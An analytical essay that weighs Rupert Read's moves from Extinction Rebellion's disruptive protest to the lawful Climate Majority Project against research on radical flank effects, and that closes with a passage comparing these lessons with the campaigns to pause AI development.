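# Rupert Read's Extinction Rebellion and Climate Majority Project strategy as a model for AI activism

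## Extinction Rebellion, 2018 to 2020: what disruption won and where it stopped

Rupert Read (born 1966) is a British philosopher who taught at the University of East Anglia until 2023. He was also a Green Party politician, serving as a councillor in Norwich and standing for the British and European parliaments. In 2018 he joined Extinction Rebellion (XR), a new climate group that became famous for blocking roads and bridges. He was one of its main spokespeople and sat on its political strategy group. By 2021 he had concluded that support for XR could grow only so far, and in 2023 he founded the Climate Majority Project to organise people who do not think of themselves as activists. The campaigns to pause AI development, which some XR members have since joined, face a similar choice between disruption by a committed few and milder action by many. Whether his answer is useful to them depends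 first on what XR's disruption achieved and why it stopped working.

A social movement's radical flank is the part whose aims or methods go further than those of its established organisations. The radical flank effect is the help or harm this flank does to the rest of the movement. In *Radical Flank Effects*, the sociologist Herbert Haines treats "radical" as a relative term that depends on how legitimate outside audiences find a group's goals, language and tactics. Haines had studied donations to seven American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970 (Waging Nonviolence, 2022). White donors gave more to the moderate organisations as radical ones grew up alongside them, according to a summary by Social Change Lab, a protest research group.

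Read's 2021 essay *What next on climate?* gives two reasons why a radical flank might help. It can shift the Overton window, the range of policies that are acceptable to discuss in mainstream politics, so that older organisations start to look respectable. It can also serve as a threat that ministers who refuse to deal with the moderates will have to deal with the radicals. According to Read, Martin Luther King made roughly this argument to the Kennedy government, with Malcolm X as the alternative. XR meant to be a radical flank from the beginning. It occupied Greenpeace's offices before it tried to occupy any government building, which annoyed many people at Greenpeace and made XR's position clear.

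### The plan

XR grew out of Rising Up!, a small network of experienced activists whose earlier campaigns had mostly failed to attract attention. *Extinction Rebellion*, Carvalho and Gardner's chapter for an Oxford handbook, traces the idea to a strategy paper that Roger Hallam, one of the activists, wrote in December 2017. Campaigners generally believed that people stop listening when they hear how bad climate change is. Hallam accepted that this might be true of most people, but thought that between 1 and 5 per cent would be frightened into acting. He thought a campaign should ask those few to break the law and, if necessary, go to prison.

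*Extinction Rebellion*, a 2020 collection of Read's essays edited by Samuel Alexander, describes how this was supposed to work. People willing to face arrest, "arrestables" in XR's vocabulary, would block the capital's streets for days without violence, while a larger group of sympathisers gave them legal, financial and moral support. The police would then have to choose between leaving the city blocked and arresting large numbers of peaceful people, which ties up the courts and tends to win sympathy for those arrested. As the numbers rose, both options would become harder to bear, until the government preferred to negotiate.

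XR based its target for participation on the work of the political scientist Erica Chenoweth. In Chenoweth's historical data on nonviolent campaigns, active participation by 3.5% of a population was associated with success. XR wrote the 3.5% target into its principles.

XR made three demands: that the government and the media tell the truth about the climate and ecological emergency, that the country reach net-zero carbon emissions and stop destroying biodiversity by 2025, and that a citizens' assembly decide how to do so. Members of a citizens' assembly are chosen by lot, like jurors, to hear evidence and recommend policy. Ireland had already used such assemblies on a range of social and environmental questions. XR wanted its assembly to have binding power. The third demand was clever politics because it let XR call for drastic change without writing its own manifesto, and so present itself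 as outside the parties.

### April 2019

About 1,000 people came to XR's first public protest, outside Parliament at the end of October 2018, and the police arrested fifteen. In April 2019, thousands of people occupied bridges and other sites in central London for two weeks, and the police made more than a thousand arrests. Many of the protesters were fairly new to protest. Carvalho and Gardner cite a study in which nearly three-quarters of those in London had taken part in ten demonstrations or fewer. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) counts over 4,000 mentions of XR in British print media that month.

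Concessions followed quickly. Late in the protest, a delegation met Michael Gove, then environment secretary, in a meeting that Read says he arranged. The next day Parliament declared a climate and environment emergency. Theresa May's outgoing government then wrote a target of net-zero emissions by 2050 into law, and parliamentary select committees set up a climate assembly. Each of these answered one of XR's demands but fell well short of it. The declaration was symbolic, the net-zero date was twenty-five years later than XR had asked for, and the assembly could only advise. Read himself calls the result "partially successful".

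Read is surest of XR's role in bringing about the assembly. He says hardly any politician had heard of such assemblies in early 2019 and almost nobody except XR was arguing for one, so he regards XR as "unquestionably" the cause. He is slightly more careful about the net-zero law, saying the government might have passed it anyway, though he thinks this very unlikely.

The scholarly support is thinner. Carvalho and Gardner note that governments, universities and the Catholic Church declared climate emergencies after XR's protests, but that doesn't establish that the protests caused the declarations. Greta Thunberg's school strikes and the publicity for a David Attenborough documentary on climate change were happening at the same time, and Read himself says that XR shifted the debate in concert with both. Public opinion certainly moved, and Read points to a poll at the end of the April protests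 in which two-thirds of Britons agreed that there was a climate emergency. But Berglund and colleagues warn that causation may run the other way, with public concern making a movement grow. They also cite work on American ecology, antinuclear and peace movements in which protest rarely changed policy unless public opinion and political allies were already favourable. Read's claim about the assembly looks the strongest, because the assembly was an unusual idea with one conspicuous sponsor, whereas plenty of people had wanted tougher emissions targets for years.

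### Canning Town

XR returned to London in October 2019 with about twice as many people. The police tried to ban its protests across the whole city, which brought civil liberties groups and other campaigning organisations to its side. (XR later won a court case against the ban.) The plan was working more or less as its designers had hoped when a small group of members decided to disrupt the London Underground.

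More than 4,000 members voted in a poll on the messaging app Telegram, and by Read's account an overwhelming majority opposed the action. The political strategy group unanimously advised against it. The protesters went ahead anyway, early in the morning at Canning Town, an east London station whose passengers at that hour were mainly working class. Two protesters climbed onto the top of a train, and people on the platform dragged them down. One of the two kicked out while being dragged down and was beaten until other commuters intervened.

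XR's theory of change depended on the public watching heavy-handed authorities confront peaceful protesters, but at Canning Town the protesters were in conflict with the public. Read posted an apology on Facebook in which he called the timing "quite simply catastrophically stupid", while XR's national media team went on praising the action. He also complained that XR had no procedure for disowning something done in its name. Local groups could set their own strategy so long as they kept to nonviolence and XR's broad aims. This freedom had helped XR grow, but it also allowed a handful of people to go ahead despite several thousand votes against the action.

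Read says that, as a result, donations dried up and "the era of XR's growth was over". A pamphlet that he wrote with two other members in early 2020, reprinted as an appendix to the book, reports YouGov polling for XR in which its popularity had fallen to 5%. They do not give the earlier figure, and they blame some of the trouble on remarks that Hallam had made about the Holocaust. Berglund and colleagues instead date XR's loss of momentum to the coronavirus pandemic. But the pandemic cannot explain polling from before the first lockdown, so XR had probably already stalled when lockdown stopped its street protests. XR had also campaigned to make climate the issue in the general election of December 2019, to no visible effect, and the Conservatives won a majority of eighty. Read and a co-author conceded afterwards that the 2025 target had become almost unachievable.

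Read blames Canning Town only in part. He thinks XR would have reached a limit sooner or later anyway, because even Britons who worry about the climate do not worry enough to risk arrest. If he is right, better discipline would only have postponed that limit, so a group that copies XR could not rely on discipline alone to keep growing.

### The 3.5% calculation

As part of his case, Read compares XR's membership with 3.5% of the British population, which he puts at 2 million people (2.3 million would be closer, but the difference doesn't affect his argument). He estimates that XR had around 3,000 active members in April 2019 and perhaps 6,000 in October. Six thousand is 0.3% of the 2 million needed, or about 0.01% of the population.

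A more generous count would include everyone at XR's largest event, a "grief march" in October 2019. Read's essay puts attendance at 10,000 to 12,000 and the earlier pamphlet puts it at 25,000, but even the higher figure is only 1.25% of the target. Read himself hoped for similar numbers at the time. The headline of Sinclair's *Morning Star* interview, *We could get 20,000 or 30,000 people willing to take direct action*, quotes him.

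XR doubled between April and October and then stopped doubling, which suggests it had reached a ceiling. The size of the gap alone does not establish one, because a group of 6,000 that keeps doubling every six months would pass 2 million in a little over four years.

It is also unclear whether 3.5% was ever the right target. Carvalho and Gardner collect other scholars' objections that XR treated social change as though it obeyed a law of nature, and that it applied to a democracy a finding from countries that were not democracies. In the pamphlet, Read and his co-authors argue that the crowds in the Philippines, where mass protest brought down a government, were a symptom of much wider popular support, and that this support, together with defections from the regime, decided the outcome. Hallam had noticed that successful uprisings involve certain numbers of participants, arrests and prisoners,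 and inferred that a movement which reaches those numbers will succeed. That does not follow, because a group might reach 3.5% by methods that turn the other 96.5% against it, and so lack the wider support that the number used to indicate. A small example came in October 2019, when XR had nearly twice as many arrests as in April but achieved less.

### What researchers have found about radical flanks

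Read's claim that XR opened up space for others describes a positive radical flank effect, which is hard to test with historical cases. Radicals may turn to disruption because moderates are already gaining ground, in which case disruption and moderate gains will rise together without either helping the other. Chenoweth and Kurt Schock have complained that research on the subject "tends to reflect biases of case selection and context". Experiments avoid this problem but are somewhat less realistic.

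*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments. In the first, 1,116 people read about two animal rights groups. One was moderate and was described the same way to everyone. The other held marches and teach-ins in some versions; in others it blocked traffic, doused meat trucks with blood and entrails, and in some cases advocated violence. Average support for the moderate group was 5.25 on a seven-point scale among people who read about radical tactics, and 5.01 among the rest. The second experiment repeated the comparison with climate groups, 1,656 people and a hundred-point scale. Support for the moderate group was 73.2 among people who read about radical tactics and 69.3 among the rest. Willingness to act for the moderate group was also higher, at 53.1 compared with 48.9.

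These effects are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation for support in each experiment. In the first experiment, radical tactics also cut support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, a loss roughly four times the moderate group's gain. The effects came almost entirely from tactics, and a radical agenda without radical tactics made almost no difference. Simpson and colleagues point out that their design may favour a positive result, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession and no hostile newspaper or politician lumped them together.

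The best evidence from a real protest concerns Just Stop Oil, a later British group that blocked the M25, London's orbital motorway, for a week in November 2022. For *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) used surveys of the same 1,415 people before and after the protest. In Social Change Lab's account of the study, the share who supported Friends of the Earth, a long-established moderate organisation, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew most also tended to show the largest increases in support for Friends of the Earth and identification with it. Each extra point of awareness was associated with 0.09 points more support and 0.14 points more identification.

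But average awareness rose by only 0.21 points. If the coefficients are in the units of the survey scales, the protest accounts for about 0.02 of the total 0.06 rise in support. The obvious candidate for the rest is the COP27 climate summit, held during the same fortnight. The association between awareness of Just Stop Oil and support for climate policies was slightly negative and not statistically significant.

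There is less disagreement about how disruption affects the groups that use it. Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments on protest movements, including animal rights, anti-abortion and anti-Trump movements. According to a summary by Stanford Graduate School of Business, people identified less with a cause when its supporters used tactics that were harmful to others or highly disruptive. The researchers call this the activist's dilemma, because the same tactics are good at getting attention. Feinberg and Willer also worked with Simpson on the flank experiments, and the two sets of results are compatible, because a disruptive group can make itself unpopular while making a more moderate group in the same movement more popular.

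The main disagreement is over whether extreme protest helps more moderate groups and whether it harms the cause. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports an experiment on a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens, who read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. The more extreme the action, the less participants supported the group and measures such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and the less willing they were to join the climate movement. Extreme action did not increase support for a more moderate climate group.

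Other studies find more limited damage. Joly reports a survey experiment in which people disliked obstructive climate protests but did not withdraw support from the protesters' goals. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, in which disruption alienated people from the activists but did not reduce support for the wider movement. Berglund and colleagues conclude that three years of Just Stop Oil did not turn the British public against net zero, and they describe the survey evidence for a positive flank effect as very slight.

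The French sample is nearly three times the size of Simpson's two combined, and a transport blockade is much closer to what XR did than throwing stones at oil workers' cars, as the radicals did in Simpson's climate experiment. A positive flank effect is therefore possible, but small and easily lost. All of this work measures public opinion, so it doesn't quite test Read's claim that months of XR disruption changed what politicians thought they had to talk about, and it doesn't test the threat to ministers.

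The choice of target may also matter. Social Change Lab had also commissioned three YouGov surveys of about 2,000 people each around Just Stop Oil's protests in April 2022, and found no evidence that the protests had reduced support for climate policies. The group suggests this was because the protesters blockaded oil depots, which disrupted fewer ordinary people. Read had made a similar argument inside XR in the summer of 2019, when he urged it to target London City Airport and the financial district and put less effort into blocking streets.

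In 2021 Hallam and others went back to blocking roads with a new group, Insulate Britain, whose members sat down on motorways to demand home insulation. The reaction was furious. Read noticed that commentators kept saying they already understood the need for climate action, and asking why anyone would protest to convince them. Very few had said that to XR in 2018. He took this as evidence that XR had changed people's minds, and as a reason to doubt that the movement needed another radical flank next.

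## The moderate flank argument and the Climate Majority Project

Read's 2021 essay calls for what he names a moderate flank, a larger and mostly lawful movement that uses the space XR opened up. "Moderate" here means moderate compared with XR. It does not mean centrist, and Read is happy for his moderates to go on strike. The essay takes many detours, but its argument comes down to five premises:

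1. XR acted as a radical flank, widened what British politics would discuss, and then hit a ceiling.
2. Averting collapse requires rapid change across the whole economy, and nobody can bring that about without fairly broad consent from businesses, elites and, above all, citizens.
3. Climate campaigners are not an oppressed group freeing itself. They act largely for future generations and other species, so few people care enough to risk arrest.
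4. A movement that makes its members agree about other contested causes will stay small.
5. Most people can do something useful through their work, as parents or in their local community.

If all five hold, the next climate movement should ask less of each person than XR did and appeal to far more people.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. In a 2023 podcast interview, Accidental Gods' *#197 Inspiring the climate majority with Prof. Rupert Read*, Read contrasts climate change with the hole in the ozone layer, which officials and engineers could fix without asking much of anyone else. Climate policy affects almost everything people do, so he thinks a majority must at least go along with it. That seems right, but people can accept a policy, or vote for it, without joining a movement. Read's case for a mass movement therefore also depends on a claim he makes in an opinion piece,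 DeSmog's *The Former Extinction Rebellion Campaigners Rallying A Climate Majority*, that governments will not deliver adequate policies of their own accord and only a mass movement will make them.

The fifth premise also has a gap, because it shows only that people could act, not that they would. Read thinks few will risk arrest because the climate struggle calls for selflessness, but selflessness may be just as scarce at work. His answer is for employees to start with small requests about their firms' suppliers, travel and lobbying, and to strike only if employers resist. His colleague Peter Kramer suggests in an endnote that early successes would make people more ambitious, so a modest campaign might become transformative. This is plausible, though neither of them gives an example of it happening. Read admits that British union law makes such strikes difficult, but he doubts that Sainsbury's,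 a supermarket chain, could easily sack staff for demanding less food waste. He may be right, but a supermarket has its own reasons to waste less food. A harder test would be oil company staff demanding that their employer stop drilling.

The campaigner Richard Murphy recommended the essay on his blog, Tax Research UK (2021), and one reader replied that moderate groups already existed, naming Friends of the Earth, Greenpeace and the school strikers. Read had expected this objection. He doubts that the older organisations will mobilise people as parents, employees and neighbours, and thinks mainly new ones will do it. He doesn't really explain why the older ones couldn't learn to do this. Friends of the Earth gained a little support in the surveys taken around the M25 protest, so an established group can benefit from a radical flank without anybody founding a new one.

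### Hallam, Malm and the case for going further

Hallam drew the opposite lesson from XR's stall. He reasoned that if XR had become familiar, a more radical group might make it look respectable, as XR had done for Greenpeace. He created a political party, Burning Pink, which vandalised the Green Party's offices, and then helped to start Insulate Britain. Read objected that this only works while there is room for a group more radical than the existing ones. The public already thought XR had gone as far as anyone could, and too far, so a more radical group would attract hostility without making XR look any milder. He also thought escalation might provoke an authoritarian reaction, and pointed to the police bill then before Parliament.

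Andreas Malm, who wrote *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021), and the philosopher John Foster defend sabotage that damages well-chosen property, but never hurts people, to impose costs on the industries responsible. Read doubts that it would work, though he does not object to it as violence, since he draws a firm line between damage to property and damage to life. The best example in its favour is Sea Shepherd, a marine conservation group that has rammed whaling ships and won fairly wide praise. Read replies that Sea Shepherd has not changed the wider debate about the oceans, where industrial fishing continues, and that its tactics look legitimate mainly because the high seas have so little law enforcement.

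He then falls back on the third premise. Malm is puzzled that climate activists have committed so little sabotage, and Read thinks this is because hardly anyone wants to. This reply is weaker than it looks, because a plan that needs 2 million people fails without wide enthusiasm, but a few dozen saboteurs could do a lot of damage. Read's better reply is the second premise, and he writes that "there is no Leninist solution to the climate tragedy". Saboteurs might close a pipeline, but they could not make the public consent to living without what it carries.

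A movement that gives up disruption may also drop out of the news. Another of Murphy's readers said London colleagues had been very angry about the protesters on the Underground train, but would not otherwise have noticed XR. After Read repeated his case in a 2024 talk, *Both/and?*, a pseudonymous reader pointed out that Martin Luther King had been one of the most hated people in America, and called the idea of moderates waiting to join a "misguided fantasy".

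Read answers in the talk that worsening weather will bring in people of every political background, and that they will stay away from anything they find shrill or lawless. He also told his audience that the radical flank effect had partly reversed, citing forthcoming research by Social Change Lab. The M25 study, published that year, mildly contradicted this, so the evidence was more mixed than he suggested. In the podcast interview, he concedes that a moderate flank is less "mediagenic" than XR and will probably grow more slowly.

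It is also doubtful that the space XR opened has lasted. King's College London's *UK's sense of urgency on net zero and support for climate policies* (2026) found that 29% of the public wanted Britain to reach net zero before 2050, down from 54% in 2021. The share who saw no need to reach it by 2050, or wanted no target at all, rose from 9% to 26%. Disruptive protest was common for part of this period and then declined, so the figures cannot show whether the protest or its decline reduced the urgency. Read wrote in 2021 as though XR's effect on opinion would last, but by this measure much of the urgency has gone.

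The essay's postscript argues that the moderate flank is really the more radical one. XR imagined that citizens' assemblies could help turn everything round quickly, whereas Read's moderates accept that a lot of damage is now unavoidable and prepare for it. They also change workplaces and neighbourhoods directly instead of asking the government to do it, and they try to work with people whose politics they dislike. All this may be true, but it changes the meaning of "radical". A radical flank helps moderates because it alarms outsiders, which a community garden does not do. Read's colleague Morgan Phillips puts it better when he wonders whether this kind of work is "more radical but less confronting".

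### From essay to organisation

"Moderate flank" was always a placeholder. Read and his colleagues consulted brand advisers and then tested six statements on focus groups. The winning statement began with the claim that climate change was much worse than people had thought, then added that blocking streets would not work, that politicians were pretending nothing was happening, and that ordinary people lacked leadership and a collective voice. Read had not been sure that people would accept such a grim opening. The exercise was a sensible way to choose a message, but people who like a statement won't necessarily act on it.

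In spring 2023 XR itself held a lawful gathering in London, the Big One, which by Read's account drew tens of thousands of people. He took the turnout as evidence that milder tactics bring in more people. It probably is, but attending a weekend rally takes much less commitment than the workplace campaigns he has in mind. Soon afterwards he and other former XR organisers launched the Climate Majority Project, which hoped to become an "irresistible political force", as Holder reported in *Climate Majority*.

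Read describes the project as a mixture of think tank, umbrella for existing groups and incubator. Soon after the launch it was supporting about five young organisations, and he said all of them had since found other funders. One was MP Watch, whose members monitor what their MPs do about the climate. The project later supported others, including a network for climate-concerned professionals and Wild Card, which presses big landowners to rewild their land. The project's own money has come from individual donors, crowdfunding and the Open Society Foundation.

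*The Climate Majority Project* (2024), a book that Read edited with Liam Kavanagh and Rosie Bell, combines the project's theory with chapters by local organisers. The theory has four parts: telling the truth about the climate, helping people cope with it emotionally, taking serious action, and building a shared understanding that others are acting too. The last part is meant to correct a well-documented misperception. According to Prospect, 80% of people in Britain are concerned about climate change, but most underestimate how many others are. American research has found that 80 to 90% of people make the same mistake. People who wrongly think they are in a minority may not bother to act, so the project tries to make the majority "aware of itself".

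*Prospect*'s columnist interviewed Read and Caroline Lucas, the former Green MP who became an adviser to the project in late 2024, and complained that the project had no rallying cry. XR, by contrast, could ask people to block a road. Read replied that there was no single call to action, and his advice was to "find your place and add your unique talents". The columnist ended up "none the wiser". Read's answer follows from the fifth premise, since a lawyer and a farmer can do different things about the climate. But it leaves newcomers to work out their own first step, and people who don't think of themselves as activists are probably the least likely to do so.

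### The campaigns

The Climate Majority Project's current campaigns are more specific. Climate Courage Schools is for schools and parents, and the project argues in its report on education that pupils need emotional support in class and a sense of belonging to an effort big enough to matter. "Regulate Us. Better." has businesses ask for better rules, as the title suggests. A working group deals with insurance, an industry Read singled out in 2021. He wanted insurers to lobby for climate action to save their own business model, and to refuse cover to companies that add to the risk.

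SAFER (Strategic Adaptation for Emergency Resilience), the campaign for local communities, shows most clearly how the project thinks moderate action leads to bigger change. According to the Morning Star's summary of the report behind it, Read, Bell and Kavanagh describe a "soft denial" in which people accept the science but assume leaders have the problem in hand. Preparing their own street for a flood might lead people to question that assumption, even though more warnings may not.

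The campaign therefore starts with local hazards. It favours measures that deal with a hazard near its source, such as restoring peatland to hold back rainwater, over flood walls, which are expensive and can fail. It also includes training in local skills and support for people's mental resilience, because neighbours who trust each other recover faster. People who do this work should better understand what causes the floods and be readier to support cuts in emissions. According to *Could ‘strategic adaptation’ combat climate breakdown & the surging hard right?*, the project also hopes to reconnect with working-class people, which matters for a group whose founders had seen the Canning Town protest backfire.

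There is some evidence for the first step. A survey of 7,000 people, described in King's College London's *People want action on climate change adaptation and mitigation to improve lives*, found that support for adaptation rises significantly when people see tangible examples such as heatproofed homes. Most people also supported adaptation and emissions cuts equally and did not distinguish between them. This is a mild problem for a strategy that puts adaptation first, and it does not show that taking part in adaptation makes people more supportive of emissions cuts.

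The project cites as results Moors for the Future, which restores peatland, Sheffield's Grey to Green scheme, and nature projects in the Devon town of Tiverton. These are real achievements, but the credit belongs to the people who run them, and the first two are older than SAFER. They show that this kind of adaptation is practical, but not that a national campaign can cause more of it.

The same difficulty affects the project as a whole. Its reach is easy to show, since it has Conservative signatories, a book, five reports, a fair amount of press coverage and a first public forum, held in March 2025. But none of these is a change in policy, and by Read's account policy has moved the wrong way. In *The case for ‘Climate Popularism’* (2026), an article for Resilience, he complains that the Labour government has again postponed a rise in fuel tax. XR, by contrast, could point to a parliamentary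 climate assembly within about a year of its first protest.

The project says openly on its *Publications* page that its theory of change describes the conditions in which serious climate action might emerge, rather than setting out planned actions, predicted effects and performance indicators as charities usually do. Read defended this approach in his 2024 talk, arguing that there are no short cuts and that policy will improve only after millions of people have been persuaded. He may be right, but the theory is very hard to test. The project could go on for years without anyone being able to tell whether it was slowly succeeding or having no effect.

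### Climate Popularism

In October 2026 Read and Lucas published *Climate Popularism*, a report that turns the project's approach into a programme for political parties. They had outlined the idea early in 2025 in a *New Statesman* article, *It's time for climate populism*. They advised starting with what people already worry about, such as energy bills, cold homes and flooding, and saying less about an invisible gas and a distant target. The policies include insulating homes, natural flood defences, locally grown food, and electricity at close to cost price for people who live near wind or solar farms.

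One reason they give for leading with adaptation is that the damage has begun. In *Adaptation* (2026), Read and the project cite a looming El Niño, shortages caused by the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, and a suppressed government report on the risks to Britain from the collapse of nature. Another reason is that protection benefits the people who pay for it. The third premise of the 2021 argument was that climate action mostly helps others, so few will make sacrifices for it, but a household benefits directly when it insulates its loft or avoids a flood. If adaptation leads people to cut emissions, Read will have found a way round the problem he thought had limited XR.

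Some climate campaigners fear that governments will treat talk of adaptation as permission to stop cutting emissions. In *The Hard Right is Coming for Climate Politics* (2026), Read answers that adaptation cannot replace prevention and that "every fraction of a degree" is still worth fighting for. Many of his examples serve both purposes. An insulated house, for instance, needs less fuel and stays cooler in a heatwave.

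Read told *Prospect* that the actual work "will barely mention the word climate". Climate Outreach, a climate communication charity, has warned, though not about Read specifically, that when campaigners stop talking about the benefits of climate policy, opponents can easily portray it as an unnecessary political project. Saying so little about climate would also fit poorly with Read's insistence on truthfulness and with the focus groups' preference for a statement that opened with how bad climate change had become.

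The report is also meant to appeal across parties. Three prominent Conservatives, Lord Deben, Lord Randall and Ben Goldsmith, had already signed the project's founding statement, as had Swampy, a veteran environmental protester. Read thinks that mobilising the left alone cannot succeed, and he and Lucas want active support from a majority and acquiescence from nearly everyone else. But their 2025 article also proposed higher taxes on the very rich and a central role for trade unions, which went well beyond what the Conservatives had signed. Read and Lucas also present popularism as a way to beat Reform UK, the right-wing populist party that was leading one national poll at the time. The coalition therefore has to win over many of Reform's voters while opposing their party.

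The fourth premise causes the most trouble here. Read does not want a climate movement to impose conditions such as support for open borders or for every part of the trans rights agenda. One objection is that silence on these matters also excludes people, because a refugee or a trans person may not feel welcome in a movement that treats their rights as a distraction. Read replies that people who campaign on such causes are welcome, so long as they don't require everyone else to agree. He adds that activist jargon already shuts out most of the population, and that if the movement stays small, nastier politicians will take up the climate issue instead. This is a fair answer to the charge that he wants to drive anyone out, but it gives less guidance on what to do when an ally blames migrants for pressure on food or water. Read condemns such scapegoating, so his movement would have to take a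 side on at least one contested cause.

The Green Party of England and Wales has recently tried something close to the opposite. Its leader, Zack Polanski, practises a combative "eco-populism", and party membership nearly quadrupled in his first year, according to Jacobin's *Zack Polanski's Eco-Populism Could Do With More Socialism* (2026). The economist James Meadway argues in *Eco-populism or barbarism?* (2026) that Westminster paid attention only when Polanski gave a speech demanding that fossil fuel companies pay for wildfire damage. Both are evidence that conflict attracts members and publicity. Lucas and Read call the party's approach polarising, in remarks to the *New Statesman* that Read quotes in *Invite* (2026).

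Polanski lost a by-election in Holborn and St Pancras to Labour by 45% to 33% a week before their launch event, as Jeffery reported in *Holborn by-election decisively ends the Green wave* (2026). One by-election proves little, but a party can quadruple its membership and still be far from the majority that Read says the climate needs.

Citizens' assemblies are the clearest holdover from XR. A *Guardian* column that Read quotes with approval highlights the report's "decisive turn" towards them, and they suit a cross-party programme because no party controls them. XR expected an assembly to set off the transformation, but Read no longer does. In the 2021 essay, assemblies come at the end, as a way for the public to decide what to do once enough people want action.

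## The campaigns to pause AI and what they take from the climate movement

XR's demand for a citizens' assembly with binding powers has reappeared in campaigns about AI. Pull the Plug, a British group, wants legally binding assemblies to decide how AI should be developed. Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in the film industry, set it up in late 2025 with Frieda Lurken, whom Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes as a co-founder of XR. (Transformer is a news site about AI policy.)

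Most of the other groups want an AI pause, a halt to developing the most capable AI systems until agreed safety conditions are met. They mainly fear superintelligence, AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, and they think nobody yet knows how to control it. Pull the Plug worries more about what existing AI does to jobs, privacy and the environment. Campaigners have long been split along this line into "AI safety" and "AI ethics" camps, and a climate-style mass movement would probably need both.

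### The groups

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023. It is now a federation of national groups that hold lawful protests and lobby politicians. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a funding appeal by da Rui and Fournes from June 2026, reported that PauseAI had built groups in more than fifteen countries in three years on less than $600,000, and warned that the money would run out in October. PauseAI was still holding marches in late November.

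PauseAI US is a separate organization led by Holly Elmore, a former animal welfare activist. Stop AI uses illegal direct action. According to PauseAI, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded it in 2024 because PauseAI's leaders would not let them take such action. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reports that police arrested Reichstadter and two others in February 2025 for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. Reichstadter had previously campaigned on climate change and other causes. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) describes his two-week hunger strike over climate change outside a Florida mayor's offices in 2022. He used the same tactic against AI companies in September 2025.

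ControlAI runs advertising campaigns and lobbies legislators rather than holding demonstrations. Its best-known success was persuading British MPs and peers to sign a statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

Da Rui and Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, explain this division of labour with a scheme from the activist Bill Moyer. Moyer thought a movement needs citizens who accept the cause, change agents who organise them, reformers who work inside institutions, and rebels who force the issue onto the agenda. Da Rui and Fournes call PauseAI a change agent and ControlAI a reformer. They say that most people mistake PauseAI for a rebel because it protests, but that its protests are meant to show politicians how many voters care. Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, had told them she agreed with them but needed more public support.

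PauseAI sees a use for "radical activists that stretch the Overton window", but it refuses to ally with anyone it expects to foster violence or use tactics that would undermine its aims. It would therefore like to benefit from a radical flank while keeping well away from it, which is sensible if outsiders can tell the groups apart.

### The march of 28 February 2026

PauseAI's British branch and Pull the Plug organised the march with help from Assemble, which promotes citizens' assemblies. PauseAI's event page, *March Against the Machines*, billed it as the "first-ever coalition march of AI activist groups". The march started outside OpenAI's London office and went through King's Cross, past the offices of Meta, Google DeepMind and Google.

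An earlier invitation, PauseAI's *AI Safety March*, asked the chief executive of every AI company to support a pause "in principle", on the condition that every other developer paused at the same time and independent auditors checked that they had. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already agreed to this, according to a PauseAI press release (2026). The demand was modest, since a chief executive could agree to it without changing anything the company does. Agreement might still help PauseAI, because companies that had all promised to stop together would find it harder to argue that the race is unstoppable.

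Many marchers had come because of other concerns. PauseAI's speakers talked about extinction and autonomous weapons, but Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple, spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Three picture-book authors and illustrators brought a flag that called AI "the thief of everything". Data centres and their water use came up often. A marcher with a master's degree in computational intelligence was worried about being turned into a paperclip, a reference to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that harms everyone in pursuit of a trivial goal.

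Estimates of the turnout vary widely. PauseAI counted more than 300 people, Transformer estimated 300 at the peak, and Pull the Plug claimed 500 over the whole day. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), an XR media volunteer put the crowd in the "thousands". Organisers have little reason to undercount their own march, so a few hundred is almost certainly right. This was still far more than the few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer.

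The XR volunteer thought the march matched XR's three demands: tell the truth about the technology, act now on safeguards, and decide together through bodies such as citizens' assemblies. The match is loose, since XR's second demand set a target and a date. The volunteer also says that a passer-by, a lawyer worried about his own job, asked about her biggest fears. She thought first of warfare and surveillance but began with data centres because they were easier to explain to a stranger.

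The day ended in a church, where participants discussed their hopes and fears in small groups over free food. Da Rui and Fournes report that people who had come out of concern about present-day harms ended up supporting a pause of their own accord. This is encouraging for PauseAI, but the account comes from an organiser, and these people had just spent the afternoon among placards demanding a pause. They also were not chosen by lot, so they could not represent the public as a real citizens' assembly might.

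*Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* objects to the mixture, describing "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing" and a reluctance to lend weight to it. In the *Spectator*, Evans describes what appears to be the same march blocking three lanes of traffic near Euston Road and trapping an ambulance for a few minutes. XR's protesters had blocked roads on purpose, but a march intended only to show numbers can annoy people in the same way by accident.

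### Lessons from climate campaigners

Social Change Lab, a protest research group, argued in a 2025 article for Waging Nonviolence that resistance to AI was still a set of scattered local fights, whereas the climate movement had turned fragmented concerns into a global call for action. In a report on AI activism published the same year, the group found that most advocacy had been "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy".

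In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the report, says she thinks AI campaigners should copy the climate movement's mix of varied tactics and a shared goal. Climate groups' tactics range from street protest to shareholder activism and electing green candidates, and she thinks this works because they all want to slow and reverse the heating of the planet. AI campaigners already have the variety, but striking screenwriters, villagers fighting a data centre and researchers worried about extinction have no such goal in common. Rogers suggests that the groups meet regularly to look for one, though she is unsure they would find it.

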